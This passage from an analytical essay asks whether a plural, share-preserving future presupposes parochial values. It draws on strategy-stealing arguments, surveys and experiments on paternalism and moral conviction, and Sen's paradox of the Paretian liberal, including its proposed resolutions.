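Forethought suggests a reason to expect some positive *c*. Whatever people want, they will probably acquire knowledge, spread life, build complicated things and satisfy preferences along the way, and some of this may be good in itself. The effect is limited because people who want something only as a means tend to produce less of it. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible and Bob only wants to be well read, so Alice ends up with far more books. Two factions can sometimes do better by deliberately creating things they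 both value. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they might create beings with plenty of both, and each would then value the other's resources almost as highly as its own.

If *c* is below 1, the faction still wants a larger share, though less urgently. If *c* is 1, it doesn't mind who owns what. Above 1, it would rather give resources away than keep them, as a rich faction might if it cared more about a destitute neighbour's first acre than about its own millionth. Dufwenberg and colleagues derived a related condition for markets in which people care about their own consumption and about how consumption possibilities are distributed. Such a market is efficient, taking prices as given, if and only if no redistribution of income would benefit someone without hurting anyone. A settlement that froze every faction's share could likewise prevent a transfer that both the giver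 and the receiver wanted.

### A share that may be worth nothing

The straight-line formula doesn't fit a faction whose only wish is that some practice exist nowhere, because *V* is then 1 if the practice is absent everywhere and 0 otherwise. Such a faction can hold 90% of the world and keep the practice out of its own domain, but a single offender in the other 10% makes *V* 0. Raising its share to 99% doesn't change this if the offender is in the remaining 1%.

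The strict faction also has little use for a guarantee about expected shares. Suppose a faction can have either a certain 90% of the world or a gamble with a 10% chance of getting all of it and a 90% chance of getting nothing. Any faction described by the straight-line formula should take the certain 90%, whatever its *k*. If the strict faction expects an offender in any territory it doesn't control, the certain 90% is worth 0 to it and the gamble is worth 0.1, so it should gamble. It may still copy other factions' ways of gaining influence, but it wants that influence to forbid things. Controlling its own domain is worth nothing to it unless every other domain is also free of offenders.

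The number of neighbours matters more than their size. Suppose each neighbour has a 5% chance of allowing the practice, independently of the others. The chance that none allows it is about 60% with ten neighbours and about 0.6% with ninety-nine. A lifeless universe would satisfy this faction completely, but a future with many independent value systems is close to the worst arrangement for it, even if each of the others is very unlikely to allow the practice.

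A more believable faction might value its own domain at *s* and subtract a fixed penalty, say 0.5, if the practice exists anywhere. If it holds 90% of the world and the practice exists somewhere, it gets 0.4, the same total as a faction with a *k* of 5. The two would want different remedies, because the faction with a *k* of 5 gains from each unit its neighbours lose, while the other gains nothing from reducing the practice until it is eliminated entirely.

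### When someone gains from destruction

So far the shares have always added up to 1, as Taylor's proof in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* requires. A commenter noted that subtracting 1/*n* from each of the *n* players' shares makes such a game zero-sum, meaning that gains and losses cancel.

Resources can be destroyed, so if the faction holds *a* and everybody else holds *b*, *a* + *b* can fall below 1. The faction's total is then *a* − *kb*. If *k* is above 0, the faction gains a little when a neighbour's farm is destroyed, even if it never acquires the land; if *k* is 0, it gains nothing. A war that destroys *d* units of its own resources and *D* units of its neighbours' leaves it better off whenever *kD* is greater than *d*. With a *k* of 5, it could lose four units for every one its neighbours lose and still be better off. A faction would prefer to see everything destroyed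 only if *k* exceeds *s*/(1 − *s*), but any *k* above zero is enough for it to want its neighbours' resources destroyed.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of the eleven possible failures by cause. Some happen because certain goals make influence easier to gain. For example, it is easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose achievement is easy to check. Others happen because people want things besides influence, such as staying alive and staying in touch with the rest of the world without going insane. The rest happen because the world is not zero-sum. Groups can threaten to destroy value. Groups that want others to have less can try to shrink the total. Small groups can also leave it to large ones to provide public goods, such as reducing the risk of extinction.

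One step in Taylor's proof requires the teams' expected amounts to add up to 1, and it fails if the total can shrink. For example, a minority of three players out of twelve might have a policy that destroys most of the resources, which the majority then copies in three teams of three. The game is still symmetric, so all four teams still expect equal amounts. But if only a fifth of the resources survive, each team expects 0.05 instead of 0.25, and the majority keeps its three-quarters share of a much smaller total.

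If the minority wanted ruin in the first place, the majority has already brought about most of what the minority wanted. Wei Dai raised this case in the same discussion. He noted that some people want to kill everyone, for example to eliminate suffering, and could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. They don't need anything left at the end, so they don't have to gather flexible influence as efficiently as their rivals.

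Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves all the participants worse off than some available alternative would. His examples are an arms race and a wasteful rush to colonise space. The usual remedy is coordination, since nobody wants the waste. For example, two parochial factions that burn each other's crops would both gain from a truce. But if one of them thinks the other's crops make the world worse, it sees part of the burning as a benefit and has less reason, perhaps none, to agree to a truce. Whole-world values can therefore weaken strategy-stealing itself when destruction is possible, even though they leave it intact when the total is fixed.

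A numerical example also illustrates Finnveden's point about public goods. A project that lowers the chance of universal extinction by one percentage point is worth *V*/100 to each faction. A parochial faction with 10% of the world values it at 0.001, a tenth of what it would be worth to a sole owner, and so has some reason to leave the work to others. If the faction mildly dislikes its neighbours, with a *k* of 0.05, the project's value to it falls to 0.00055. At a *k* of 0.2 the value is negative, and the faction would prefer the project to fail. If the faction instead values its neighbours' uses at +0.5, the project is worth 0.0055 to it. The world may therefore be safer if small factions are fond of one another than if they are indifferent.

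### Three meanings of "presupposes"

Whether share-preserving pluralism presupposes parochial values depends on what "presupposes" means. The reasoning can be valid without parochial values. A paperclip maximiser cares about the whole world, but if its neighbours make no paperclips, it still gets exactly a proportionate part of what it values. Nor are parochial values enough to make true the premise that a faction keeps value in proportion to its share. Suppose a sect cares about nothing outside its borders but wants to build a single temple that would take 30% of the world's resources, and part of a temple is no use to it. With a 10% share, it gets nothing.

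We might instead mean that, given what people are like, the hoped-for future will come about only if most factions are parochial. This is an empirical claim. A survey showing that many people care about what strangers do wouldn't settle it, because we would also need to know whether they mostly approve or disapprove, how strongly, and how large their factions are. If people generally like to see others flourish in their own ways, their whole-world values help bring that future about. If a faction with 1% of the world finds even a small part of what the others do abominable, it may already be past its threshold.

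Finally, we might mean that parochial values are required only for the outcome to be fair. Whether they are depends on what fairness measures. Suppose two factions have half the world each. One has a *k* of 0 and a total of 0.5, while the other has a *k* of 3 and a total of −1. If a division is fair when each faction gets a proper share of resources to use as it likes, this one is fair, and the second faction's distress doesn't change that. This view doesn't require people to have parochial values, but it does assume that only the parochial part of their values gives them a claim on anyone else, which is a moral principle that needs a defence.

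The same division is plainly unfair if fairness means that factions with equal shares do about equally well by their own values. The usual statement of the hope, that each value system will do as well as its share allows, sounds more like this second kind of fairness. The strategy-stealing argument, if it works, secures only the first kind.

### A weaker condition that is enough

Strict parochialism requires indifference to everything a neighbour could possibly do, and the hope for a plural future can make do with less. Let *W* be the value that a faction places on everything that actually happens in the other domains, compared with dead rock, so that *V* = *s* + *W*. It is enough that, for every faction,

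*W* ≥ −*es*

where *e* is some small fraction. In words, what happens elsewhere must not, on balance, cancel more than a small part of what the faction gets from its own domain. If *e* is 0.2, every faction keeps at least four fifths of its proportionate part. A parochial faction meets the condition automatically, since its *W* is always zero. So does a utilitarian whose neighbours are mostly happy. The condition still takes for granted that a faction's own domain is worth something to it in proportion to its size, so it can't help the sect with the temple.

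This condition is hardest for small factions to meet. With *e* at 0.2, a faction that has 90% of the world can have a *k* of up to 1.8. The limit falls to about 0.022 for a faction with 10%, and to about 0.002 for one with 1%. A faction that small must be nearly indifferent to the rest of the world or find enough there that it likes.

The condition depends on what the neighbours do as well as on what the faction values. A faction that abhors slavery meets it if nobody keeps slaves and may fail it if somebody does. A settlement can't easily change what people value, but it can ban some uses of a domain, and how much a ban helps a faction depends on how concentrated the faction's objections are. Suppose two factions each hold 10% of the world and have a *k* of 0.2, which gives each a total of −0.08. The first objects only to a practice that takes up 1% of its neighbours' resources, and it values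 resources used that way at −20 per unit. If the settlement bans the practice and the resources go to something the faction considers worthless, its total rises to 0.1, its proportionate part. The second faction values everything its neighbours do at −0.2 per unit, perhaps because it thinks they all worship wrongly. Banning 1% of their activities would barely change its total, and the settlement would have to change how nearly everyone else lives to satisfy it.

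## How far people's values reach

People could meet this weaker condition if they cared little about what strangers do or mostly approved of it. The most direct test would be to ask them how much of their own wealth they would give up to turn a stranger's domain into dead rock. The experiments and surveys below cover more ordinary situations, in which people can interfere with strangers, object to their bargains or share money with them.

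### Interfering with strangers

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne the power to limit a stranger's options. One set of options was €15 in half a year and nothing now, €2 now and €12 later, or €4 now and €2 later. Anyone who took the last option instead of the first gave up €9 in total. The people in charge could strike out any options as long as they left one, and their decision didn't affect their own pay. They could also advise against an option. They knew that the stranger would rank all three without seeing which ones remained, so striking one out couldn't spare the stranger any temptation.

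Participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% of participants never removed an option.

This is meddling in Carlsmith's sense, because what people do with their own money is their own business if anything is. But it was mostly well meant. The people who imposed restrictions generally believed that the stranger would be better off, and 86.3% of all participants gave another stranger an extra euro when it cost them nothing. They seem to have projected their own ideals, since the more patient they were with their own money, the more patience they required of others. The pattern also held across borders, where lighter drinkers were more in favour than heavier drinkers of raising alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country. That is about as close as a laboratory study can get to another faction's domain.

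Well-meant interference of this sort counts little against the weaker condition. Someone who removes the €4 option thinks the stranger is about to make a mistake, but presumably does not think the world would be better without the stranger.

Many people who have a view about what is good for a stranger decline to impose it. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, ran two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant was responsible for a person who was about to choose between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. That person had the odds wrong and would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds. About 85% of participants in the first experiment were willing to tell him the odds, but only about a third were willing to take the choice away and give him the $4. It made little difference whether the mistake was his own fault.

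In the second experiment, some participants had to pick one of the two options for him, and about 70% picked the $4. So about twice as many people thought the $4 was better for him as would force it on him when they could let him choose instead. This experiment measures restraint more than meddling, because the intervention served the person's own preferences. The participants closest to meddling were the 17.5% whom Bartling and colleagues classed as caring about his welfare but judging it by a standard other than his own preferences.

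Pocket money is a mild test, and people object more strongly to some bargains between consenting adults. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 US residents whether they would legalise payments to kidney donors, which American law has prohibited since 1984. Each respondent considered one of eight schemes, which differed in whether the donor got cash or something like tuition vouchers, whether it was worth $30,000 or $100,000, and whether a public agency or the patient paid. Respondents then said whether they would support their scheme under each of five assumptions about how many extra transplants it would bring.

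About 46% supported payment whatever the gain in transplants, 21% opposed it whatever the gain, and 18% switched from opposition to support once the gain was large enough. Most of the firm opponents also gave up money for their view. When respondents could earn money by letting the researchers donate to a foundation that favours compensating donors, only 21.4% of these opponents agreed, compared with 42.9% of everyone else.

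The 21% look like the strict faction that wants some practice to exist nowhere, but the survey can't establish that they are. Elias and colleagues describe a respondent's attitude to a scheme with a simple formula,

*U* = *P* + *rQ*

where *P* is how she feels about the scheme's rules, *Q* is the number of extra transplants and *r* is how much each one matters to her. She supports the scheme if *U* is at least zero. The largest gain in the survey was enough to meet the whole demand for kidneys. If her *P* is very negative, she will say no even to that, although a still larger benefit might have changed her mind.

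Not all of this opposition is meddling, either. Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient paid than when a public agency did, mainly because respondents thought it unfair if kidneys went to those who could afford them. A poor patient on the waiting list is not a party to the sale, but the sale may affect her chance of a transplant. Her complaint is more like Arrow's complaint about factory smoke than his distaste for distant heathens.

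### Conviction and concern at a distance

People apply some of their attitudes more widely than others. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tastes, conventions and moral convictions. People readily tolerate tastes that differ from their own. They see conventions as binding only within a particular society, so Americans think it wrong to drive on the left at home but fine in Britain. They tend to feel that their moral convictions are true everywhere.

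Psychologists measure moral conviction by asking people how closely their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. A pooled analysis of 21 issues from three studies, with more than 4,700 observations, found a correlation of 0.44 between the strength of people's moral conviction and their belief that their position applies in all times, places and cultures. The correlation is substantial, but many people could still hold a strong conviction and apply it only to their own society.

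Skitka and colleagues also review evidence that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue want more social and physical distance from those who disagree with them, a result researchers have found in both the United States and China. Such people also sit farther away from someone who disagrees, are less willing to compromise, and bargain more aggressively in economic games based on political issues.

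Wanting to keep away from people isn't quite meddling, and it might even make separate domains attractive. A border will satisfy someone who only wants his opponents out of sight. But if he also believes that his position applies everywhere, he will still have something to object to after they move away.

Other results in the review are more worrying for any settlement that relies on agreed procedures. In one study, participants read about a criminal defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by vigilantes. Those who were morally certain he was guilty thought his death equally fair in both cases. The procedure affected participants' view of the outcome only when his guilt was unclear.

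The evidence so far has mostly concerned disapproval and correction, but people's values can also lead them to show goodwill to strangers. For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries, nearly all by telephone. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000 between two people with the same standard of living, and could keep none of it. In some questions, one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour, fellow believer or member of the same ethnic group, and the other was a random stranger from the respondent's country. In another, one was a compatriot and the other was someone from anywhere in the world.

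On average, respondents gave 37% of the money to the more distant person. About 27% of respondents split it equally, and 6% always gave everything to the nearer person. Country averages ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, but differences between countries accounted for only 8.4% of the variation between individuals.

In the economists' model, each person attaches a weight to every other person's consumption. The weight is *g* for the nearer person and *d* for the more distant one. Under a standard assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to the recipient, the distant person's portion is *d*/(*g* + *d*). Someone who gives the distant person 37% therefore cares about them a little under 0.6 times as much as about the nearer person.

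That ratio describes how altruism falls off with distance, but not how much altruism there is to begin with. If both weights were a thousand times smaller, the ratio would be the same. Someone who cared about nobody might split the money evenly because he had no reason to do anything else. The questions don't measure meddling either, since they are about who should get the money, not what anyone may do with it. Still, people who shared more evenly were somewhat more likely to say they had recently helped a stranger, so the answers probably reflect some real concern.

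Cappelen and colleagues asked half the sample what would be morally right instead of what they would do. This changed the average portion for the nearer person by only 0.6 percentage points. Evidently many people think it is right to favour their own, so thinking about what is morally right doesn't always extend their concern to everyone.

If a person's domain is their own household or circle, strict parochialism looks false of most people today. Most of the Americans in *Free to Fail?* would correct a stranger's mistake, and a person with parochial values would have no reason to. Strict parochialism might be closer to the truth if a domain were a whole country, because most of these studies concern strangers within the same country. The weaker condition is harder to judge. Much of what people feel about strangers is goodwill, which helps satisfy it, but about a fifth of respondents in the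 kidney survey rejected the scheme they were shown even if it would meet the whole demand for transplants.

### Would everyday values stay near home?

Even if most people now met the condition, their values might change before anyone divided up the stars. The settlement in *Stratified Utopia*, with everyday values near the Earth and exotic ones in distant galaxies, depends on four premises:

- resources go to whichever values care about them most;
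- everyday and exotic values have comparable influence at the time of the division;
- the two still want different resources at that time;
- the division lasts.

Only the third premise, which the author thinks is 45% likely, requires everyday values to stay local. The author supports it by introspection. The part of the author that enjoys weekend parties feels no joy at imagining that the universe is ten times larger than we thought, and no loss at imagining that it is a tenth of the size.

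The essay gives several reasons why parochial values might persist. Some of these values concern particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, which a replica in another galaxy could not replace. People might also fix their present values early because they foresee that they would otherwise end up competing for stars they don't currently want. They might refuse any reflection that threatened their attachment to their families. Or the division might happen before their values had time to change.

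There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Someone might tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, and it would pursue galaxies its owner never wanted. People who care about status might want whatever their rivals have, although the author replies that status depends more on price than on quantity, and land near the Earth would be expensive. Long conversations with a superintelligence might lead people to see the world in terms of fundamental physics, in which no place is specially "here", and this would directly undermine parochial values, which require singling out some domain as "ours". The author also admits that introspection about something as abstract as the size of the universe may be unreliable.

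The argument from sacred places is good evidence that some values will stay local, but not that they will be compatible. The author concedes this in the comments, noting that some people would mourn if the Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Separate domains can't satisfy two faiths that want the same hill, no matter how many galaxies are available.

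The argument has a larger gap, because people who stay local need not have parochial values. The third premise covers only which resources people want, not what they object to. A woman who wants only a house, a family and a party at the weekend has no use for Andromeda, but she might be horrified to learn that its owners were running simulated torture chambers there.

The essay proposes "firewalls" that would stop information from the outer regions reaching the inner ones, partly because ordinary life might seem trivial compared with what happens elsewhere. Firewalls could solve a problem for people with parochial values, since news from outside changes life at home. But for the woman who objects to torture in Andromeda, they would only keep her from finding out about it. The essay also describes its innermost region as our world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty,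 so it assumes that people there have already settled some of the disputes that divide people today.

### What great wealth would buy

Forethought considers a more hopeful argument in *Convergence and Compromise*. After AI has automated the economy, the people who control society's resources could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants. The selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner, since a second house adds less to a person's life than the first, while rescuing a second child matters as much as rescuing the first. Very rich people might therefore spend nearly everything on others, even if they were only slightly altruistic.

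An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is ln(*s*) + *c*/1,000, where *s* is what she spends on herself and *c* is what she spends on a cause, both measured in comfortable present-day incomes. Until *s* reaches 1,000, another unit spent on herself is worth more to her than another unit spent on the cause, so with one income she gives the cause nothing. With a million incomes she spends 1,000 on herself and gives the cause the other 999,000, or 99.9% of her wealth, although her values haven't changed.

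Forethought accepts that most resources would go to whichever preferences are slowest to be satisfied, but warns that these need not be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss are twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. Others might collect galaxies, build endless shrines to themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. People could also have an insatiable wish to promote a mistaken ideology.

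Present-day billionaires offer only weak support for the hope that people become overwhelmingly altruistic once they have far more than they need. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income. This may understate their generosity, since some may plan to give more later, and even a billionaire is poor by the standards of the future Forethought has in mind.

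The argument from abundance also leaves open whether the preferences that win will be parochial. They could be parochial, like a man's wish for endless copies of himself in his own domain, or not, like his wish for more art than his rival has. The same arithmetic applies to disapproval. In the invented example, the woman's cause could be stopping something that strangers do in their own domains. At present she might dislike it too little to spend anything on stopping it, but with a million incomes she would spend nearly all of them on it. She would no longer lack the money, though restraint of the kind that Bartling and colleagues observed might still hold her back.

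Patience could have a similar effect over time. As Forethought notes, people who care about the distant future tend to save more, so they may come to own more of the world. They may include altruists, but also patient egoists and zealots.

### After long reflection

People in the far future might think about their values for much longer than anyone has so far, with help from AI advisers more capable than any philosopher. Today's surveys are weak evidence of where that would lead, partly because people have reasons to profess what those around them profess, and often come to believe it in time. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president had a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing the Church to give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

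Much of the present agreement between moral views may also be temporary. People of nearly every outlook want health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they want for its own sake. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences can both support a cure for malaria. But their ideal lives might look very different, and each might think the other's life was getting worse. They would then gradually lose the goodwill towards each other's projects that now makes the weaker condition easier to meet.

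Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. If there is no moral truth, it is hard to see why reflection should lead people to the same views. If there is one, most people may find it so alien that they do not want to act on it. Forethought therefore puts more hope in trade between people with different views than in widespread agreement.

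Reflection could also make people less inclined to meddle. Participants in the Cologne experiment wrongly assumed that strangers' choices would resemble their own, which affected the restrictions they imposed. Better information might have changed those restrictions. Participants did respond to what they knew about the strangers, and were stricter with those who said they were unhappy about being impatient than with those who were content to be. But correcting factual mistakes removes only the disagreements that depend on them, and many people may not want to reflect further. Forethought suspects that people today would most often dismiss such reflection as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealised selves as undesirably alien.

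The reach of people's values can change without any deep reflection. Skitka and colleagues note that over the last fifty or sixty years, attitudes to smoking have shifted from a matter of taste towards a moral one. A survey taken before that shift would have found people tolerant of their neighbours' smoking, and would have been a poor guide to their grandchildren's views. The participants in these studies were also all human, so the results don't show what AI factions would want.

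The figures are more useful if the factions reach a settlement early, before their values have had much time to change. The people who agreed to it would then be much like the participants in these studies, and some would object from the first day to what their neighbours did.

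## Sen's paradox: rights over one's own sphere against unanimous preference

Objections like these can leave every faction worse off by its own values, even if nobody ever crosses a border. When neighbours care enough about each other's conduct, leaving each in charge of its own domain can lead to an outcome that all of them like less than another one within reach. The economist Amartya Sen found the oldest exact version of this problem. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of ranking outcomes can always respect both a minimum of personal liberty and everybody's unanimous preferences. ("Paretian" comes from Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who wanted to compare outcomes without measuring one person's satisfaction against another's.)

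### One book and two readers

Sen considers methods that take each person's ranking of complete outcomes and produce a single social ranking. He asks little of the social ranking, only that any finite list of outcomes should contain one at least as good as all the others. He then sets three conditions:

1. Unrestricted preferences: the method works whatever rankings people happen to have. (Economists call this "unrestricted domain", which has nothing to do with the domains of factions.)
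2. The Pareto principle: if everybody prefers one outcome to another, it is socially better.
3. Minimal liberty: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes, so that whichever of the two that person prefers is socially better. The idea is that the pair differs only in something private, such as whether he sleeps on his back or his belly.

In Sen's example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that a London jury cleared of obscenity in 1960. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, but would most like Prude to have to read it.

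| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The contradiction takes three steps:

- Whether Prude reads is Prude's business, and he prefers nobody reading to reading it himself. So nobody reading is better than Prude reading.
- Whether Lewd reads is Lewd's business, and he prefers reading it to nobody reading. So Lewd reading is better than nobody reading.
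- Both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. So Prude reading is better than Lewd reading.

Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so none is best. Picking an outcome without ranking them doesn't help, because if we treat liberty and unanimity as limits on what society may pick, together they rule out all three.

Geist (2009) divides the general proof into three cases. If the two people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it. If their pairs share one outcome, we get the cycle above. If one person is decisive over *x* and *y* and the other over *z* and *w*, let the first rank the four outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and the second rank them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Society must then rank *x* above *y* by the first person's right, *y* above *z* by unanimity, *z* above *w* by the second person's right, and *w* above *x* by unanimity, which is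 a cycle.

Sen's paradox doesn't require characters as peculiar as Lewd and Prude, though the story of the book invites mockery. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, proposed a comic strip in which Lewd keeps acquiring pornographic novels and Prude keeps trying to burn or dynamite them.

### Two factions and two domains

With one book and two possible readers, the men can't really decide independently. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) point out in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* that somebody has to allocate the book. Separate domains remove that complication.

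Suppose one faction, the herders, keeps animals in crowded sheds because this makes meat slightly cheaper. Another faction, the miners, digs for ore in a mountain in its own domain that the herders hold sacred. Each faction values its own practice at +1 and the other's at −3.

| What happens | Value to the herders | Value to the miners |
|---|---|---|
| Sheds and mining | −2 | −2 |
| Sheds only | 1 | −3 |
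| Mining only | −3 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The herders gain 1 by keeping the sheds and the miners gain 1 by digging, whatever the other faction does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both practices continue and each faction gets −2, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped.

This case also produces Sen's cycle. The herders' right over their own domain makes "sheds and mining" better than "mining only", and the miners' right makes "mining only" better than "neither". But both factions prefer "neither" to "sheds and mining", because each minds the other's practice more than it would mind giving up its own. Each faction only wants that one practice to stop, and has no wish to corrupt or govern the other.

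### Where the conflict comes from

If both factions have parochial values, the −3s become zeros. Each then gets 1 when both practices continue, and neither can do better.

The same holds for any number of factions. When a parochial faction changes its own domain to suit itself, its total rises and the others stay the same. When everybody prefers one outcome to another, moving to the preferred outcome raises every total. Each step up Sen's social ranking therefore raises at least one total and lowers none, so the steps can't form a cycle, and liberty and unanimity don't conflict.

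The political theorist Jacob Levy drew much the same conclusion in the comments on Holbo's post. In his view, people move too easily from the idea that some actions affect only the person who takes them to the idea that people have preferences only about themselves. The comfortable belief that everyone gains if everyone minds their own business depends on that mistake, and it fails once some people are sadists or want to outrank others.

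So parochial values are sufficient but not necessary to remove the conflict. Suppose the herders and miners value each other's practices at −0.9 instead of −3. Each then gets 0.1 if both continue and 0 if both stop, so they no longer agree that stopping would be better. Each would still be much happier if the other faction stopped, but liberty and unanimity no longer conflict.

One parochial faction can also be enough to prevent the conflict. If the herders don't care about the mountain, they already have everything they want, and no alternative appeals to both sides. Because the Pareto principle strictly requires everyone to prefer a change, a single contented monastery among a hundred factions would also prevent unanimity. The monastery case is a technicality, though, because economists also use a stronger version of the principle, which counts an outcome as better if somebody prefers it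 and nobody minds. The monks wouldn't mind if the herders and miners both stopped, so the conflict returns under that version.

With many factions, even faint objections can add up. In the world of a hundred equal factions, each considers every other faction's conduct a fiftieth as bad as its own is good. If that conduct is a single practice, they would all prefer that nobody did it, because each faction's objections to the other 99 together outweigh the good it sees in its own conduct.

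The same problem can arise when people value a shared good and nobody objects to what anyone else does. In an example from Forethought, a million people each own a galaxy, and each values spending it on simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as spending it on a good they all share. Each gets 1,000 units of value if they all choose simulations, and 1,000,000 if they all choose the shared good. Separate control still leads them to choose simulations, the outcome they all like less.

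### Asking people to mind their own business

Julian Blau suggested in 1975 that the paradox arises because people care more about someone else's private choice than about their own. A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is, but Blau saw that one preference is plainly stronger than another if it covers the same stretch of the ranking and more. Prude prefers nobody reading the book to Lewd reading it, and those two options are the top and bottom of his ranking. His preference about his own reading covers only the upper half. Lewd likewise cares more about Prude's reading than about his own. If two people have one private pair each, the cycle can arise only when both of them meddle in this sense.

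We could therefore escape the paradox by assuming that such people don't exist, or by suspending everyone's rights when they do. As Geist notes, the assumption is hard to justify when such a small example produces the paradox. The kidney survey also suggests that some people firmly object to other people's bargains. Blau's comparison doesn't help with the hundred factions, because none of them cares more about a neighbour's choice than about its own.

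*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends the difficulty to republican freedom, which Philip Pettit and others understand as not being at anyone else's mercy. It finds that this freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberty and open to the same paradox, and that restricting preferences is hard to use as a solution. The same seems true for a settlement, because a faction's control of its domain is not very secure if it depends on its neighbours happening to have agreeable preferences.

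We could leave meddling preferences out when we work out what everyone prefers, rather than forbid them. The herders' feelings about the mountain would no longer count, nor would the miners' feelings about the sheds, and keeping both practices would come out best. But we would only be treating the factions as if they were parochial. Both would still prefer the other outcome, and we would be refusing it to them because we disapproved of their reasons. The legal scholar Howard Chang objects to this. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), he would ignore preferences about other people's lives when satisfying them would leave somebody worse off, but not when everyone would gain.

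Another response is to narrow the right. Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, thought liberalism did not apply once one person's choice affected another's welfare. In reply, Sen (1971) called this version of liberalism an "empty box". It would protect a person's freedom to read a book or wear a dress only when nobody objected, and that freedom would then hardly need protection. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, take a more moderate position, letting a person decide only if the choice imposes no "strong negative externalities" on others. They interpret Sen's cycles as a sign that one person's choice is creating difficulties for another.

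That may be sensible when the problem is smoke, but when the problem is disapproval, the rule gives power to whoever disapproves most. The miners could take away the herders' say over their own sheds by hating the sheds enough, and a faction that wanted influence over its neighbours would have a reason to become more disgusted.

### Rights as limits on action

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen had misdescribed what a right is. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that rights do not rank outcomes. When people exercise their rights, they fix some features of the world, such as who reads what, and any social ranking applies only to the choices that are left. Prude may close the book, but his right to do so doesn't make a world in which he closes it better than one in which he doesn't, and Sen's cycle can't form without that ranking.

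Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, also argued that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty, and that Sen's later defence of it doesn't work. The most persuasive evidence for this view is an example about shirts that Pattanaik and Xu discuss. Two men each own a white shirt and a blue one. Their rankings are as follows, with the first man's shirt named first:

| | First man | Second man |
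|---|---|---|
| Best | White, white | White, blue |
| Second | Blue, blue | Blue, white |
| Third | White, blue | White, white |
| Worst | Blue, white | Blue, blue |

Neither knows what the other wants, so each chooses the shirt that avoids his own worst outcome, and both end up in white. But the second man prefers "white, blue" to "white, white", and these outcomes differ only in the colour of his own shirt. On Sen's definition, society has therefore violated his right. That is hard to believe, since nobody stopped him from wearing blue.

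The example also raises a worse problem for Sen's definition. The first man wants to match and the second wants to differ. If each is decisive whenever only his own shirt changes, "white, white" beats "blue, white", which beats "blue, blue", which beats "white, blue", which beats "white, white". The rights therefore form a cycle even without the Pareto principle. The same problem would arise if one faction wanted to imitate its neighbour and the neighbour wanted to be unlike everyone else. A settlement that treats control of a domain as permission to act avoids the contradiction, though the two factions may keep changing their flags.

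But a list of permitted actions doesn't capture everything that matters about a right. Pattanaik and Xu give the case of an employer who may dismiss a worker for laziness but not for being a Muslim. The physical act is the same in both cases, and only the motive makes the second a violation. They also imagine a society that has just given women the right to go out unescorted, and a husband who would punish his wife for doing so. If she would rather stay in anyway, Pattanaik and Xu see no actual violation, though they are uneasy about the threat. If she stays in only because she is afraid, they think he has violated her right, even though he never punishes her.

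A settlement would raise similar questions about domains. Suppose the miners stop selling the herders ore because of the sheds. If the herders' right protects them from this, the miners lose some control over their own trade. If it doesn't, a large enough group of neighbours could make the right worthless without entering the herders' domain.

Nozick's view removes the contradiction but leaves the −2s in place. The herders and miners each exercise their rights without violating anyone else's, yet both still prefer the outcome in which the sheds and the mine are closed. Anyone who thinks this is a loss will want the factions to be able to do something about it.

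### Waivers and contracts

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights when exercising them would backfire. Prude would like nobody to read the book. But if he insists on his right not to read it, Lewd will exercise his own right and read it, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right. The social ranking then has no cycle, with Prude reading first, Lewd reading second and nobody reading last.

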